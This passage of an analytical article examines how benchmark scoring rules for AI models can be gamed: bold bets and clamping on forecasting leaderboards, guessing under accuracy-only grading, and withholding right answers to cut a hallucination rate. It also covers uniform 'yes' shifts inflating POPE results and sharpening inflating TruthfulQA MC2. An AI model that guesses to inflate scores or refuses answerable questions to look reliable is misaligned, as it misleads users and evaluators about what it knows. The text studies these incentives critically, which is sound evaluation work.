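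Metaculus calls the new method "essentially proper" for tournaments with enough independent questions. This is reasonable, because a bet on one question then adds little to the spread of the total score. Metaculus also usually lowers the weight of questions it finds highly correlated, which addresses the election example. This works only if the organisers notice the correlation, and some shared causes, such as a pandemic, are hard to foresee.

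### ForecastBench and the square root

Since March 2026, ForecastBench's main metric has been the Brier Index, which is 1 minus the square root of the average Brier score, written as a percentage. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 50%, and one with perfect foresight scores 100%. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds originally described the index as strictly proper, but they withdrew the claim in an addendum of 5 March after two readers spotted the error.

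For a single question, the square root cancels the square, so the index equals the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. This is the linear score, which rewards certainty. A hundred questions that all depend on one event behave like a single question. With even odds, every forecast in the table above has an expected index of 50%, so the gamble no longer lowers the expected index. If "yes" had a 60% chance, an honest forecaster would expect an index of 52%, and one who claimed to be certain of "yes" would expect 60%.

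The distortion shrinks quickly as the number of independent questions grows. Kučinskas and colleagues calculate that with only ten questions, each with a 70% chance of "yes", the best report is already very close to 70%. Taking the square root also doesn't change the ranking, because ForecastBench does it after averaging. Ranking forecasters can still reward gambling, whichever scale the leaderboard displays.

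Kučinskas and colleagues argue that ForecastBench covers enough subjects and time horizons to contain many effectively independent questions. But the questions are less varied than one would expect from so large a set. In a breakdown of 6,402 questions that Paleka and colleagues reproduce, 3,220 came from one database of armed conflict and protest, and 509 asked about share prices. A stock-market crash could settle most of the share-price questions at once.

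Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters on several separate periods, each with a different starting date, so that no single event affects them all. Suppose there are four periods, each dominated by a different even-odds event. A forecaster who bets everything each time must win all four bets to beat an honest forecaster's average score of 0.25, and the chance of that is 1 in 16. ForecastBench's fortnightly rounds give some of this protection against bold bets by models that take part for a long time.

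### Grading errors that reward caution

Grading errors create the opposite incentive. Paleka and colleagues report that 1% to 5% of answers were wrong in earlier work that used a search tool to resolve questions. If the rate is 3% and a forecaster is certain that an event won't happen, there is still a 3% chance that the grader will record "yes". Under the log score, a forecast of 0.1% then has an expected loss of 0.21 nats, compared with 0.13 for a forecast of 3%.

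They analyse a strategy called clamping, which replaces every forecast below some limit t with t, and every forecast above 1 − t with 1 − t. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the grader reverses a share η of the outcomes, the best limit is

t = 2η / (1 + 2η),

and the average gain over reporting the true probabilities is 2η − ln(1 + 2η). At η = 3%, the limit is 5.7% and the gain is only 0.0017 nats per question, because few questions in this model are close to certain. A benchmark with many near-certain questions would reward clamping much more.

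Paleka and colleagues conclude that grading errors stop the log score from being strictly proper, but it remains proper for the recorded outcome. If an event has true probability p and the grader records the wrong outcome with probability η, the best report is η + (1 − 2η)p, the chance that the grader will record "yes". Clamping roughly approximates this. Anyone who needs the probability of the event itself gets a distorted number from this report.

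The Brier score gives much less reason to clamp. For the event that certainly won't happen, raising the forecast from 0% to 3% improves the expected Brier score only from 0.0300 to 0.0291. Metaculus uses the log score but already limits forecasts on yes-or-no questions to between 0.1% and 99.9%.

Some bot makers also cap forecasts in their own code. Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best* analyses a survey of bot makers from the spring 2026 tournament and found no clear relationship between capping and a bot's average score (correlation −0.03).

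### Have AI entrants gained from bold bets?

In June 2025, Paleka and colleagues were unsure whether language models bet on shared causes in this way, partly because the models' forecasts were too inconsistent with one another to amount to a single bet.

The spring 2026 survey offers some indirect evidence. Bots whose code pushed forecasts towards 0 or 1 tended to have lower average peer scores, with a correlation of −0.30 across 41 bots, but this was not significant after Metaculus corrected for testing 33 features. The correlation also doesn't settle the matter, because a bold strategy should lower a bot's average score while raising its chance of first place. Pushing every forecast towards 0 or 1 also differs from betting on one shared event, and developers may do it only to correct forecasts they think are too close to 50%.

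The rankings are noisy enough for a lucky bet to matter. The winner of the spring bot tournament averaged 18.9 peer points per question (95% interval 15.2 to 22.6), and the bot in tenth place averaged 13.9 (9.2 to 18.6). A bot from the company Preseen came third in that season's Metaculus Cup, a contest of about fifty questions for people and machines. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that the company's Preseen-Chestnut was 40th partway through the summer Cup. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models on ForecastBench's preliminary board were above the median of the superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. Only one was still above it in April, according to *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions. Luck could explain all of these changes.

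Researchers have documented a cautious shortcut on ForecastBench's market questions, which is to stay close to the market price. The main leaderboard lets models see a recent price, and Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data, Dominus (2026) calculates that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market price. None did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. Some of the top 30 entries stayed within half a percentage point of the market on 41% to 67% of questions, though this doesn't prove that they copied it.

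An entrant that stays so close to the market can make few bold bets on those questions. Its remaining forecasts could still include some, as could its forecasts on the dataset half, which has no market prices to copy. ForecastBench publishes the forecasts, so researchers could check whether a leading entrant's departures from the market on related questions all favour the same outcome.

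## Right-or-wrong grading, guessing and refusing to answer

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so a model can raise its score by guessing when it doesn't know the answer.

A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, and an abstention scores zero, so guessing has a higher average score than abstaining whenever p is above zero. For example, guessing a random date for a stranger's birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average.

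Suppose a model always answers 400 of 1,000 questions correctly. On each of the other 600, it outputs "I don't know" with probability 0.8 and otherwise gives its best guess, which is right 10% of the time. On average, it gets 412 questions right and 108 wrong. If further training moves all the probability from "I don't know" to the guesses, it gets an average of 460 right and 540 wrong. Accuracy rises by almost five percentage points, although the model has learned no new answers.

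### What a wrong answer should cost

Examiners can discourage guessing by giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a refusal, and subtracting L points for a wrong answer. An answer with a probability p of being right then earns p − L(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if p is above L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the examiner sets L/(1 + L) equal to t, which gives L = t/(1 − t). For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points.

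| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the same formula but misprints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which would make answering worthwhile above 67% confidence. An examiner can create the same incentives by awarding t points for an abstention and nothing for a wrong answer, because this only shifts and rescales the scores.

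The penalty doesn't reward excessive refusal. At a penalty of 3, a model that declines a question it has an 80% chance of getting right scores 0.2 points less on average than if it had answered. But a single threshold tests only whether the model's chance of being right is above or below one value, here 75%, so it treats 76% and 99% alike. Rewards for stated confidence avoid this by covering many thresholds at once.

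### The argument that benchmarks keep models guessing

Hallucinations are plausible falsehoods that a model states as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Adam Kalai and three colleagues argue that hallucinations start in pretraining and persist through later training because benchmarks reward guessing.

Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern a model could learn. The preprint proves, in a simplified setting, that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, a calibrated model fresh from pretraining will hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts. Hallucination is still avoidable, since a program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Later training could push a language model in that direction, but developers judge the results mainly by accuracy, which falls when a model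 declines questions it might have guessed correctly.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten benchmarks that featured in popular leaderboards in June 2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including SWE-bench, which tests software repairs, and Humanity's Last Exam. The exception was WildBench, where a language model rates replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help gets 3 or 4 and a fair one with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so an invented answer might still score higher than an honest refusal.

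*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, OpenAI's companion post to the paper of the same name, reports results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). According to the post, o4-mini got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer the other 52%. A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank o4-mini higher, even though it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

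Right-or-wrong grading indisputably rewards guessing over refusing to answer, but the survey doesn't show how much of today's hallucination this causes. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though its refusals lowered its accuracy, so developers don't always follow the incentive. Training on correctness alone also rewards guessing directly, even without a leaderboard. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the argument and extends it to reward models. If a reward model scores long, confident answers higher than accurate ones, training will push the language model towards detailed fabrications.

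### Stating the rules in the question

The argument changed somewhat before it appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. In that version, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that penalizing errors is an old idea. Their main proposal is to use open rubrics, which state the scoring rule in each question, in the benchmarks that developers already use. A model can then guess when only right answers count and decline to answer when errors are heavily penalized.

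They reran the SimpleQA comparison with and without an instruction saying that only right answers earn credit. The results are percentages of all questions.

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, usual prompt | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| o4-mini, usual prompt | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |

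Adding one instruction to the prompt reversed the ranking. GPT-5-mini answered another 61.7% of the questions and gained 5.8 points of accuracy, so about 9% of its extra answers were right. This shift is almost the same as in the 1,000-question example, but it occurred in a commercial model, whose knowledge can't have changed between the two prompts.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* also tests whether different scoring rules would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard, in which the model answers each question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Each cell in the table below gives the average score without the safeguard and then with it.

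| Model | Accuracy, usual prompt | Penalty of 1, usual prompt | Accuracy, told to guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 |

On ordinary accuracy, the safeguard makes all four models look worse. With a penalty of 1, they all look better.

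The gains in the last column are weaker evidence for the proposal. Abstaining makes no sense when only right answers count, so for that column the researchers replaced the safeguard with a prompt that picks the better of two answers. The small improvement shows that a second attempt helps, but doesn't show that a safeguard against hallucination doesn't reduce accuracy.

The last column gives a fairer comparison of what the models know. Under the usual prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 was 12 points behind Grok 4. When both were told to guess, the gap shrank to 3 points, so most of the original gap came from Claude declining to answer more often.

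When the prompts stated thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard. Their attempted answers were right less often than each threshold required, so every model would have scored higher by refusing every question. Stating the rule changes the incentive, but a model also has to judge its own chances of being right well enough to respond to that incentive.

Kalai and colleagues concede that leaving the rule out has one advantage, because real users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model that behaves well only when told the penalty could still guess too freely in ordinary use.

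### SimpleQA's F-score

SimpleQA's creators had tried to balance accuracy against guessing with a single number. Their F-score is the harmonic mean of two percentages, the share of all questions that the model gets right and the share of its attempted answers that are right. Suppose a model attempts a of N questions and gets c right. Then

F = 2 / (N/c + a/c) = 2c / (N + a).

Attempting one more question raises a by 1 whether the answer is right or wrong, and raises c by p on average. The expected F-score improves if

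2(c + p) / (N + a + 1) > 2c / (N + a).

Multiplying out gives p > c/(N + a), which is F/2. A guess therefore raises the model's expected F-score whenever its chance of being right exceeds half the current F-score.

Wei and colleagues disclosed the loophole, crediting Kalai with pointing it out, but they understated it. They warned that a model should always guess when it is at least 50% sure. That is true, but the threshold is half the model's F-score, so it reaches 50% only for a model with a perfect score, and lower-scoring models have a stronger incentive to guess. GPT-4o had an F-score of 38.4%, so any guess with more than a 19.2% chance of being right would have helped it. For a model with an F-score of 8%, the threshold is only 4%.

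In the same tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% of the questions right and 36.1% wrong and declined 35.0%, for an F-score of 35.0%. If it had answered the questions it declined and got a quarter of them right, its F-score would have risen to almost 38% and its wrong answers to 62% of the total.

Guessing more doesn't always raise the F-score, though. GPT-5-mini's F-score under the usual prompt works out to 23.4%, so extra guesses would raise it only if more than 11.7% of them were right. Only about 9% were, and the F-score fell to 22.0%.

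The F-score also penalizes the opposite exploit. A model that answers only the 100 questions it is surest of out of 1,000, and gets them all right, is 100% accurate on the questions it attempts but has an F-score of only 18%. If it also answers 300 more questions, each with a 50% chance of being right, its F-score rises to about 36%.

*Chinese SimpleQA* (2024) used the same F-score to evaluate 41 models. Wei and colleagues had also described a measure that avoids the loophole by giving wrong answers a fixed penalty, but someone has to choose the threshold. With a penalty of 9, none of the models they tested scored above zero.

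### Lowering a hallucination rate by withholding right answers

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses a fixed penalty of 1 for a wrong answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the company's benchmark of 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software, and cited the argument about guessing as a reason for it. The prompt instructs models to answer only if they are confident and states that abstaining is better than being wrong. It doesn't include the size of the penalty, so it doesn't give enough information to work out that the confidence threshold for answering is 50%.

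The benchmark reports three main numbers. Accuracy is the share of all questions the model gets right. The combined index, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* now calls the net score, is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that aren't fully right, including partial answers and refusals.

A model can lower that rate by turning wrong answers into refusals, as intended. It can also do so by refusing questions it would have got right, because each such refusal adds to the denominator and leaves the numerator unchanged. The table shows a model that starts with 40 right answers, 40 wrong ones and 20 refusals.

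| Change in behaviour | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 | 20 | 67% | 0 |
| Declines 20 it would get wrong | 40 | 20 | 40 | 33% | 20 |
| Declines 20 it would get right | 20 | 40 | 40 | 50% | −20 |
| Learns the 20 answers it lacked | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100% | 20 |
| Declines everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0 |

Learning 20 answers pushes the hallucination rate up to 100%, although the model makes exactly as many errors as before.

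The net score moves in the right direction in all these cases except the last, where it stays the same. Refusing raises the expected score only if the answer would have had less than a 50% chance of being right. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that refuses every question gets 0, which would have ranked fourth of the 36 models they tested. They add that this rarely matters in practice, since even the model that refused most often attempted 42% of the questions.

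Someone who looked only at the hallucination rate could easily choose a useless model. In an earlier 2026 ranking, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, with the lowest rate, at 1%. It almost certainly achieved this by declining to answer nearly every question.

The company's broader Intelligence Index partly reintroduces this problem. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the index weights Omniscience accuracy at 10% and 1 minus the hallucination rate at 5%, instead of using the net score. A model that refuses every question therefore gets 5 of the 15 available points. In 2025, GPT-5 at its high setting had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, which would earn 3.9 + 0.95 = 4.85 points under these weights, slightly less than refusing every question.

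### Three leaders on one benchmark

Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 in October 2026, after removing questions that had become too easy. At the start of November, a different model led on each of the three measures. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, at 54, and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

The published figures are enough to work out roughly how Gemini 4 Carbon overtook Claude Fable 5.1. Claude's net score of 46 implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini's net score and its 11% hallucination rate imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong.

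| Points lost per wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy) | 68 | 59 |
| 1 (net score) | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | about 2 | about 45 |

Claude ranks higher than Gemini if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half a point, and lower if it is larger. Someone who will check every answer might prefer Claude because it gives more right answers, while someone who can't check them would probably prefer Gemini.

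Based on its published figures, Claude would gain almost nothing on the Intelligence Index by replacing refusals with right answers. If it did so on 1% of the questions, it would gain 0.10 points for accuracy but lose about 0.11 because its hallucination rate would rise. The published figures are rounded, so the net effect could be a tiny gain instead of a tiny loss. The same change would raise Claude's net score by a full point.

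### What rankings can show about tuning

Google's models seem to have become much more willing to decline. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported in 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro led the index with 13 points, mainly because it was 14 points more accurate than Grok 4, which had scored 39%. Those figures imply that Gemini 3 Pro answered about 40% of all questions wrongly and had a hallucination rate near 85%. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11%, and the change of questions is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

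Training a model to recognise what it doesn't know, or giving it a general preference for caution, would produce the same fall, so the fall doesn't show that Google tuned the model for this benchmark. Raschka, who tracks the Intelligence Index for a gallery of model designs, warns that you can't tell from a difference in scores which design choice caused it.

Artificial Analysis compared net scores on its public and private questions across 86 models and found a correlation of 0.991, with an average difference of 0.2 points. This is good evidence that developers haven't gained much by training on the public answers. It doesn't rule out that they tuned the refusal threshold, because a model that learned to decline more often would do so on private questions too.

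The net score shows that Gemini 4 Carbon isn't just refusing at random. A model that declined a random half of its questions would halve its net score, whether positive or negative, so it couldn't reach 54 that way. To find out how often the models refuse questions they could answer correctly, Artificial Analysis could rerun both with an instruction that only right answers count. If Gemini's accuracy then rose from 59% towards Claude's 68%, much of the gap would have come from Gemini refusing instead of guessing.

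## Yes-or-no and multiple-choice tests moved by a uniform shift

Some tests don't let a model decline to answer. The evaluator fixes the possible answers in advance, compares the probabilities the model gives them, and counts the most probable one as the model's answer. A developer can then raise the model's accuracy by making one answer more probable on every question.

On a yes-or-no test, the result depends on the margin, which is the model's raw output for "yes" minus its raw output for "no". A margin of 1 means "yes" is e (about 2.7) times as likely as "no", and the model answers "yes" whenever the margin is above 0.

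### Raising every "yes"

Suppose a vision-language model, which reads pictures as well as text, answers 1,000 questions such as "Is there a dog in the picture?" The object named in the question is in half of the pictures. For simplicity, the model's margin takes only four values.

| Margin | Pictures with the object | Pictures without it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 300 | 10 |
| 1 | 50 | 30 |
| −0.5 | 100 | 40 |
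| −3 | 50 | 420 |

The model answers "yes" 390 times and gets 81% of the questions right. If the developer adds 1 to every margin, the 140 answers with a margin of −0.5 change to "yes", and 100 of those changes are correct. Accuracy rises to 87%, although the model extracts no new information from the pictures. Adding 4 would make every answer "yes" and lower accuracy to 50%.

AUROC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots correct "yes" answers against false ones at every cut-off. Here it compares the margins of pictures with the object to those of pictures without it. It stays at 0.907 after each of these shifts, because adding the same number to every margin doesn't change their order.

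The gain in accuracy also depends on the mix of questions. With 1 added, the model finds 90% of the objects that are present, up from 70%, but it also reports 16% of absent objects as present, up from 8%. If only a tenth of the pictures contained the object, the same shift would lower accuracy from 89.8% to 84.6%.

Moving the cut-off can still improve results for someone whose questions resemble the test, but it is misleading for a developer to present the gain as better vision.

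### Contrastive decoding on POPE

POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) measures object hallucination, in which a model reports objects that aren't in a picture. It asks equal numbers of questions about present and absent objects. One version picks the absent objects at random, another picks common ones, and an adversarial version picks objects that often appear alongside those in the picture.

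Contrastive decoding is a popular way to reduce these hallucinations without retraining. It runs the model once normally and once with an impaired input, doubles the raw outputs of the normal run, and subtracts those of the impaired run. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) adds noise to the picture, instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) adds a misleading instruction, and self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only the least informative parts of the picture. The impaired run should rely more on language patterns, so the subtraction is supposed to cancel their influence.

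*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) traces the improvements on POPE to two other causes. The first is a shift towards "yes". With noisy pictures, the model LLaVA-v1.5-7B missed more objects that were present, and its share of "yes" answers fell from 39.2% to 28.2% on POPE's random questions about COCO photos. Because the outputs for noisy pictures lean towards "no", subtracting them pushes the result towards "yes". If the margin of "yes" over "no" is −0.5 normally and −2 with noise, the new margin is 2 × (−0.5) − (−2) = 1, and the answer changes from "no" to "yes".

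They compared these methods with two trivial ones. One added "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt, and the other changed the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were close. On a balanced test, the hallucination rate, which is the share of absent objects that a model reports as present, equals the model's share of "yes" answers minus its accuracy plus 50 percentage points. The table adds hallucination rates calculated this way to their accuracy figures for LLaVA-v1.5-7B on COCO.

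| Method | Accuracy, random | Absent objects reported, random | Accuracy, adversarial | Absent objects reported, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 87.1% | 2.1% | 83.6% | 9.0% |
| VCD | 88.6% | 7.8% | 81.9% | 21.2% |
| SID | 87.9% | 4.5% | 82.3% | 15.6% |
| "Answer Yes if possible" | 87.6% | 2.6% | 83.7% | 10.3% |
| Near-ties changed to "yes" | 89.6% | 4.6% | 83.6% | 16.5% |

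On the random questions, VCD raised accuracy but also made the model report absent objects almost four times as often. Changing near-ties to "yes" produced higher accuracy and fewer hallucinations than VCD did.

Yin and colleagues argue that the shift helps when it brings the answers closer to an even split. That explains most of their results, but on the adversarial questions SID raised the share of "yes" answers from 42.6% to 47.9% and accuracy still fell, because too many of the new "yes" answers were wrong. VCD lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0% on adversarial questions about another picture collection, GQA, where the model already said "yes" too often.

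The second cause is the adaptive plausibility constraint, a rule usually used with contrastive decoding. It removes every token whose probability is less than a set fraction of the most probable token's. In one of their examples, the model correctly gives "no" 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. Without the rule, sampling would give the wrong answer 8.8% of the time. With the common setting of one tenth, the cut-off is 9.12%, so the rule removes "yes" and the model always answers correctly.

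This makes sampling behave more like greedy decoding, which already gives better accuracy on such questions. Yin and colleagues applied the rule to LLaVA-v1.5-7B on GQA without any contrast.

| GQA questions | Sampling | Sampling with the rule alone | Sampling with VCD | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 83.8% | 85.4% | 86.6% | 89.4% |
| Popular | 77.3% | 78.6% | 78.7% | 84.0% |
| Adversarial | 75.1% | 76.3% | 76.4% | 80.9% |

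The rule accounts for nearly all of VCD's gain on the popular and adversarial questions and for more than half on the random ones. Plain greedy decoding beats every other method in the table.

### Replacing the contrast with a constant

The follow-up *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested the uniform shift directly by adding one constant to LLaVA-v1.5-7B's margin on all 9,000 COCO questions in POPE. Greedy decoding was 85.49% accurate, and the best contrastive method, SID, reached 85.89%. Adding 0.84 to every margin gave 86.86%.

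They chose that constant using the test's own answers, which gives it a small advantage. Another comparison avoids this problem by applying each contrastive method's average shift to every question.

| Method | Accuracy with its own shifts | Accuracy with its average shift |
|---|---|---|
| VCD | 85.04% | 86.48% |
| ICD | 85.04% | 84.93% |
| SID | 85.89% | 86.43% |

For VCD and SID, the variation from question to question made the results worse. VCD also pushed 96.5% of the model's existing hallucinations further towards "yes".

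SID raised the margins of both correct and hallucinated "yes" answers, so it didn't suppress the hallucinations. It raised the margins of correct answers more, and the difference separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.691. Bendre and colleagues' conclusion that the shifts carry no information about hallucination is therefore slightly too strong.

Free-form captions showed a similar pattern. Under VCD, 57.2% of LLaVA-v1.5-7B's captions mentioned an absent object, compared with 50.0% under greedy decoding. Replacing VCD's adjustments with random noise of similar size lowered the VCD rate to 51.4%.

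### Telling a shift from better vision

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) come closest to defending contrastive decoding. In *CONCOR*, they accept that VCD and SID lean towards "yes", but find that another contrastive method, AvisC, improves both "yes" and "no" answers. The last column below is a rough estimate from the two middle columns. It assumes that the margins for present and absent objects follow bell curves of equal width.

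| Method | Accuracy | Present objects found | Absent objects reported | Estimated AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 83.12% | 74.36% | 8.11% | 0.927 |
| VCD | 83.14% | 76.64% | 10.36% | 0.920 |
| SID | 84.70% | 78.31% | 8.91% | 0.934 |
| AvisC | 84.49% | 76.02% | 7.04% | 0.938 |

SID ranks first by accuracy, while AvisC ranks first by estimated AUROC. Chen and colleagues treat SID's rise in both rates as a bias towards "yes", but a method can lean towards "yes" and also discriminate better. SID reported present objects 4 points more often and absent ones less than 1 point more often, which may be better than a uniform shift would achieve. Measured ROC curves would settle this, because they show both rates for the unmodified model at every cut-off.

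Their own fix, CONCOR, avoids yes-or-no questions. It shows a model 2,000 pictures with five candidate objects each, and measures how much the contrast raises the raw outputs for the objects in the picture relative to the absent ones. Adding the same amount to all five outputs doesn't change this measure.

However, sharpening does affect it. If the handicapped run produced half of every normal raw output, subtraction would multiply all the normal outputs by 1.5. The gap would widen wherever the model already scored the real object higher, but the ranking would never change. So it is important to check whether a method corrects wrong rankings. Chen and colleagues also examine how reliable the corrections are.

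A simpler precaution is to report how much a model favors one answer. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025) gives the share of absent objects that a model correctly rejects, and how far its share of "yes" answers is from 50%. These figures reveal a shift but don't correct for it. To compare accuracy fairly, developers could tune a constant shift for the unmodified model on separate questions, then check whether the new method is still more accurate.

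The program that reads the answers can also introduce a shift. In *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, Jayakumar and Thilak (2026) examined a scoring rule that compares the tokens "yes" and "no" in lower case without a leading space. LLaVA-v1.5-7B never produced either token in 9,000 answers, because it wrote "Yes" and "No" with a leading space. On the adversarial questions, the rule counted 924 of the model's 1,644 "No" answers as "yes", which raised the apparent share of "yes" answers from 45.2% to 76.0%.

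The F1 score, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of present objects found, fell from 82.2 to 76.1. This 6.13-point drop is larger than the adversarial gains reported in five of the six hallucination papers surveyed. None of the six describes how the answers were read, so readers can't tell whether this error affected the results.

### Scores that compare only the listed options

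Multiple-choice tests compare probabilities in a similar way. The evaluator may score the full text of each option or only its letter. TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, scores full answers. As *No One Size Fits All* (2026) explains, its MC1 score counts how often the true answer is the most probable option. MC2 allows several true answers and takes their share of the probability given to all the listed answers:

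MC2 = total probability of the true answers / total probability of all listed answers.

MC2 is the linear score applied to the listed answers, so sharpening can raise it. Suppose every question has one true and one false answer, their log-probabilities always differ by 1, and the model prefers the true one on 60% of questions. Its average MC2 is 0.546. Multiplying every log-probability by 3 raises MC2 to 0.591, while MC1 stays at 60%. If the model preferred the true answer on only 40% of questions, making the two probabilities more equal would raise MC2 instead.

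Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) raised LLaMA-7B's MC2 from 40.6 to 63.8 with *DoLa*, a method that contrasts a model's last layer with an earlier one. With a final softmax to normalise the contrasted scores, MC2 reached only 52.2, so half of the gain came from omitting that step. MC1 barely changed, at 31.9 with the softmax and 32.2 without it. For the larger LLaMA-33B, the published method raised MC2 from 49.5 to 62.3 but lowered MC1 from 31.7 to 30.5.

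Some methods have no natural scale for their scores. *CHAIR* (2025), which ranks answers with a trained classifier, multiplies the classifier's scores by 300 before computing MC2. This can't change MC1, so MC1 is safer for comparing such methods with others.

### Probability outside the options

Dividing by the total for the listed answers also hides how large that total is. Let M be the total probability of all the options. The loss on the correct answer then splits into two parts:

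−ln p(correct) = −ln(p(correct)/M) − ln M.

The first part measures how well the model chooses among the options, and the second measures how much probability it gives to anything else. In the example below, both models rank the correct option first.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 0.50 | 0.007 |
| Total for the three wrong options | 0.50 | 0.003 |
| Total for all options, M | 1.00 | 0.01 |
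| Correct option's share of M | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Loss among the options | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| Loss from probability outside them | 0 | 4.61 |
| Full loss | 0.69 | 4.96 |

Model B scores better on any metric that uses only the shares, but it would write one of the listed answers once in a hundred attempts. The other 99% of its probability might be on harmless rewordings of the correct answer or on falsehoods the test doesn't list, and the score would be the same.

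Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, prove the average form of this identity and argue that evaluators must report the probability outside the options. In their main tests, the options received more than 99.9% of the probability, so the second part was negligible. Other researchers report only the first part. For example, *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) computes calibration error and log loss from probabilities rescaled to sum to 1 over the options. The log score is still proper for the choice among those options, but it doesn't measure what the model would otherwise write.

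### More probability on the options, but not more right answers

A natural fix is to make models put more probability on the options. In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) tested a common argument for doing so, which is that a model can have the right idea and still get the question wrong. For example, if the correct option is "whirlpool bath", a model might put most of its probability on "bathtub" and give "puddle" more probability than "whirlpool bath".

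They showed that this can't happen when the outside probability is smaller than the gap between the top two options. If "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, the remaining 0.10 couldn't put "puddle" ahead even if all of it belonged to synonyms for "puddle". Model B doesn't meet this condition, because its gap is less than 0.007 and its outside probability is 0.99.

The researchers then tested six models on three question sets. When the prompt listed the options with letters and included one solved example, the options' total probability came close to 100% for every model, but accuracy rose for some models and fell for others. Across prompts, the rank correlation between total probability and accuracy ranged from −0.91 for OPT 30B on one set to 1.00 for FLAN-T5 on all three.

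An experiment on MMLU, a broad exam, helps explain the difference. Showing the models the options without the question raised the options' total probability from 0% to 67% on average. Adding the question raised it by only 3 more points but raised accuracy by 12. The total mostly reflected whether the models had been shown the allowed answers. These models are old, and the ones trained to follow instructions benefited from seeing the options, so the negative correlations may not apply to current chat models.

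### Where researchers still score options

Researchers still routinely use option scoring in 2026 for models whose probabilities they can read. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) uses it for a new trivia test and describes it as the standard protocol of a widely used evaluation library. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) describes comparing the probabilities of the letters A to D as standard for MMLU. Closed models often don't expose these probabilities, so *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) scores options for open-weight models and grades written answers for closed ones. The two methods' scores aren't fully comparable, because option scoring ignores probability outside the options, while a written answer can fall outside them.

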